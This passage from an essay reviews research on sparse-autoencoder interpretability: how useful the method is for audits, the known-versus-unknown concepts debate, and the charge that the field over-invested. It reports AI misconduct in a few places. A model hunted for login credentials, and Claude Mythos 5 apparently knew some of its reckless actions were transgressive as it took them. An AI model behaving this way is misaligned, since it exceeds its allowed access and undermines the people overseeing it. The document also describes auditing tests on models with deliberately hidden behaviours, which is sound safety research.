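Anthropic also tried changing a feature for unsafe and risky code in a session where the model hunted for login credentials. Strengthening the feature reduced the hunting because the model refused to continue more often. Weakening it also reduced the hunting, because the model tried ordinary methods instead. So even an accurate description of a feature may not tell researchers what strengthening it will do. When the team tried to explain how later training had changed the model's behaviour, it had little success with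 features and did better in some cases by searching the training data for key phrases.

These case studies are weaker evidence than a test in which auditors do not know what is wrong, because Anthropic already knew about the behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues' point about chance matches also applies, since with a very large dictionary, some feature with a sinister description may be active in almost any long transcript. Counting how often the same features are active in harmless sessions would help check this. For destructive actions, Anthropic reports such a comparison for directions that represent emotions and character traits, but not for dictionary features.

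*AuditBench* (2026) provides the kind of test these case studies lack, on models with deliberately hidden behaviours. Its dictionary tool runs a model on 50 fixed prompts and collects the 50 strongest features at each token. If the prompts averaged 100 tokens, that would be 250,000 activations, far too many to read. A second language model therefore removes features that only track grammar, and positions where the active features don't form a coherent group. The auditor doesn't have to name a concept beforehand, but depends on that model's judgement of what is worth seeing.

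Anthropic has continued to look inside its models before release. It reported that interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated the model knew some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats analysis of the model's internals as one check on whether the rest of the alignment assessment can be trusted.

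### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the mixed results. The method failed when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, remove or make the model express, and succeeded when they were looking for unknown concepts. Besides the probing results, they cite a study of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, in which prompting the model or training it further made it express a concept better than adjusting a dictionary feature did.

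Their reasoning is plausible. A reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation, so a probe with enough data should do at least as well on the original. Someone who can name a concept can also collect examples of it or ask for it in a prompt. But neither approach helps someone who needs a list of possible concepts.

Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features do less harm in discovery, because researchers can check each suggestion afterwards. If a feature leads them to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can count the clicks. Checking catches false suggestions, but not concepts the dictionary misses. A social scientist can accept an incomplete list of hypotheses, but a safety auditor may not be able to, since the missing item could be the dangerous one, as the missing grader feature illustrates.

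The division between discovering concepts and acting on known ones is also less clean than Peng and colleagues suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which, when labelled data was scarce, removing features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. That is acting on a known concept, though Smith and colleagues consider such cases niche. The verbalizer's success with the grader shows that other methods now compete with dictionaries in discovery too. Peng and colleagues classified existing results, and one of their two main successes was their own, so the rule still needs a test on tasks chosen in advance. In *Position*, the version of the paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues kept the distinction but dropped "not to act on known concepts" from the title.

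Discovery can mean learning about a dataset or about the model itself. Anyone exploring a dataset can use a feature whether or not the language model relies on it, and Smith and colleagues point out that a dictionary from one model can reveal flaws in data meant for another. The random-network results are not a serious problem for that use, but they are a problem for claims about what a model is thinking. Those claims need the kind of intervention that confirmed the planned rhyme, and most of the safety value that people hoped for in 2023 depends on such claims.

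### Whether the field concentrated too much

Kantamneni and colleagues credit the two 2023 papers with setting off considerable follow-up work. Much of that work went into designing better autoencoders. Kantamneni's team compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Researchers had been improving what they could easily measure, mainly how accurately a dictionary rebuilds activations at a given sparsity, and this did little for probing, a task someone might care about.

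Smith and colleagues drew the strongest conclusion, that the field was probably "somewhat over invested" in sparse autoencoders. They wrote that such a large investment had made most sense while the method might still transform the rest of interpretability. Their team gave fundamental research on the method a lower priority and planned to study what changes between two versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It also saw many practical uses for linear probes as monitors of unsafe behaviour that need little compute. For those who continued to work on autoencoders, it recommended finding out why they fail, or making acceptable ones with much less compute. Casper had asked Anthropic for something close to this in 2024, when he wanted practical tasks and fair comparisons.

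Others are less pessimistic. Peng and colleagues call the method underexplored, especially in the social and health sciences. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls it reasonable for someone with a promising direction to pursue a more ambitious version, as long as they don't assume that current autoencoders are already good.

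The charge of over-investment is hard to prove, and Smith and colleagues present it as speculation. Nobody has counted the researchers involved or shown what they would otherwise have found. Some of the investment also produced the large public dictionaries that Kantamneni's and Smith's teams needed to gather evidence against it. But the critics are right that broad comparisons with simpler methods came late. The first appeared in early 2025, after more than a year of work on new designs. Logistic regression was available in 2023, and a comparison on a few dozen tasks would have taken few resources next to training a dictionary for GPT-4.

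The two early successes probably both contributed to this. Anthropic's results made the method look important, and the independent group's public code made it easy for others to work on. Funding outsiders is harder to blame in itself, because Kantamneni and Engels ran their comparison through MATS, which had also supported Cunningham's work on Pythia.
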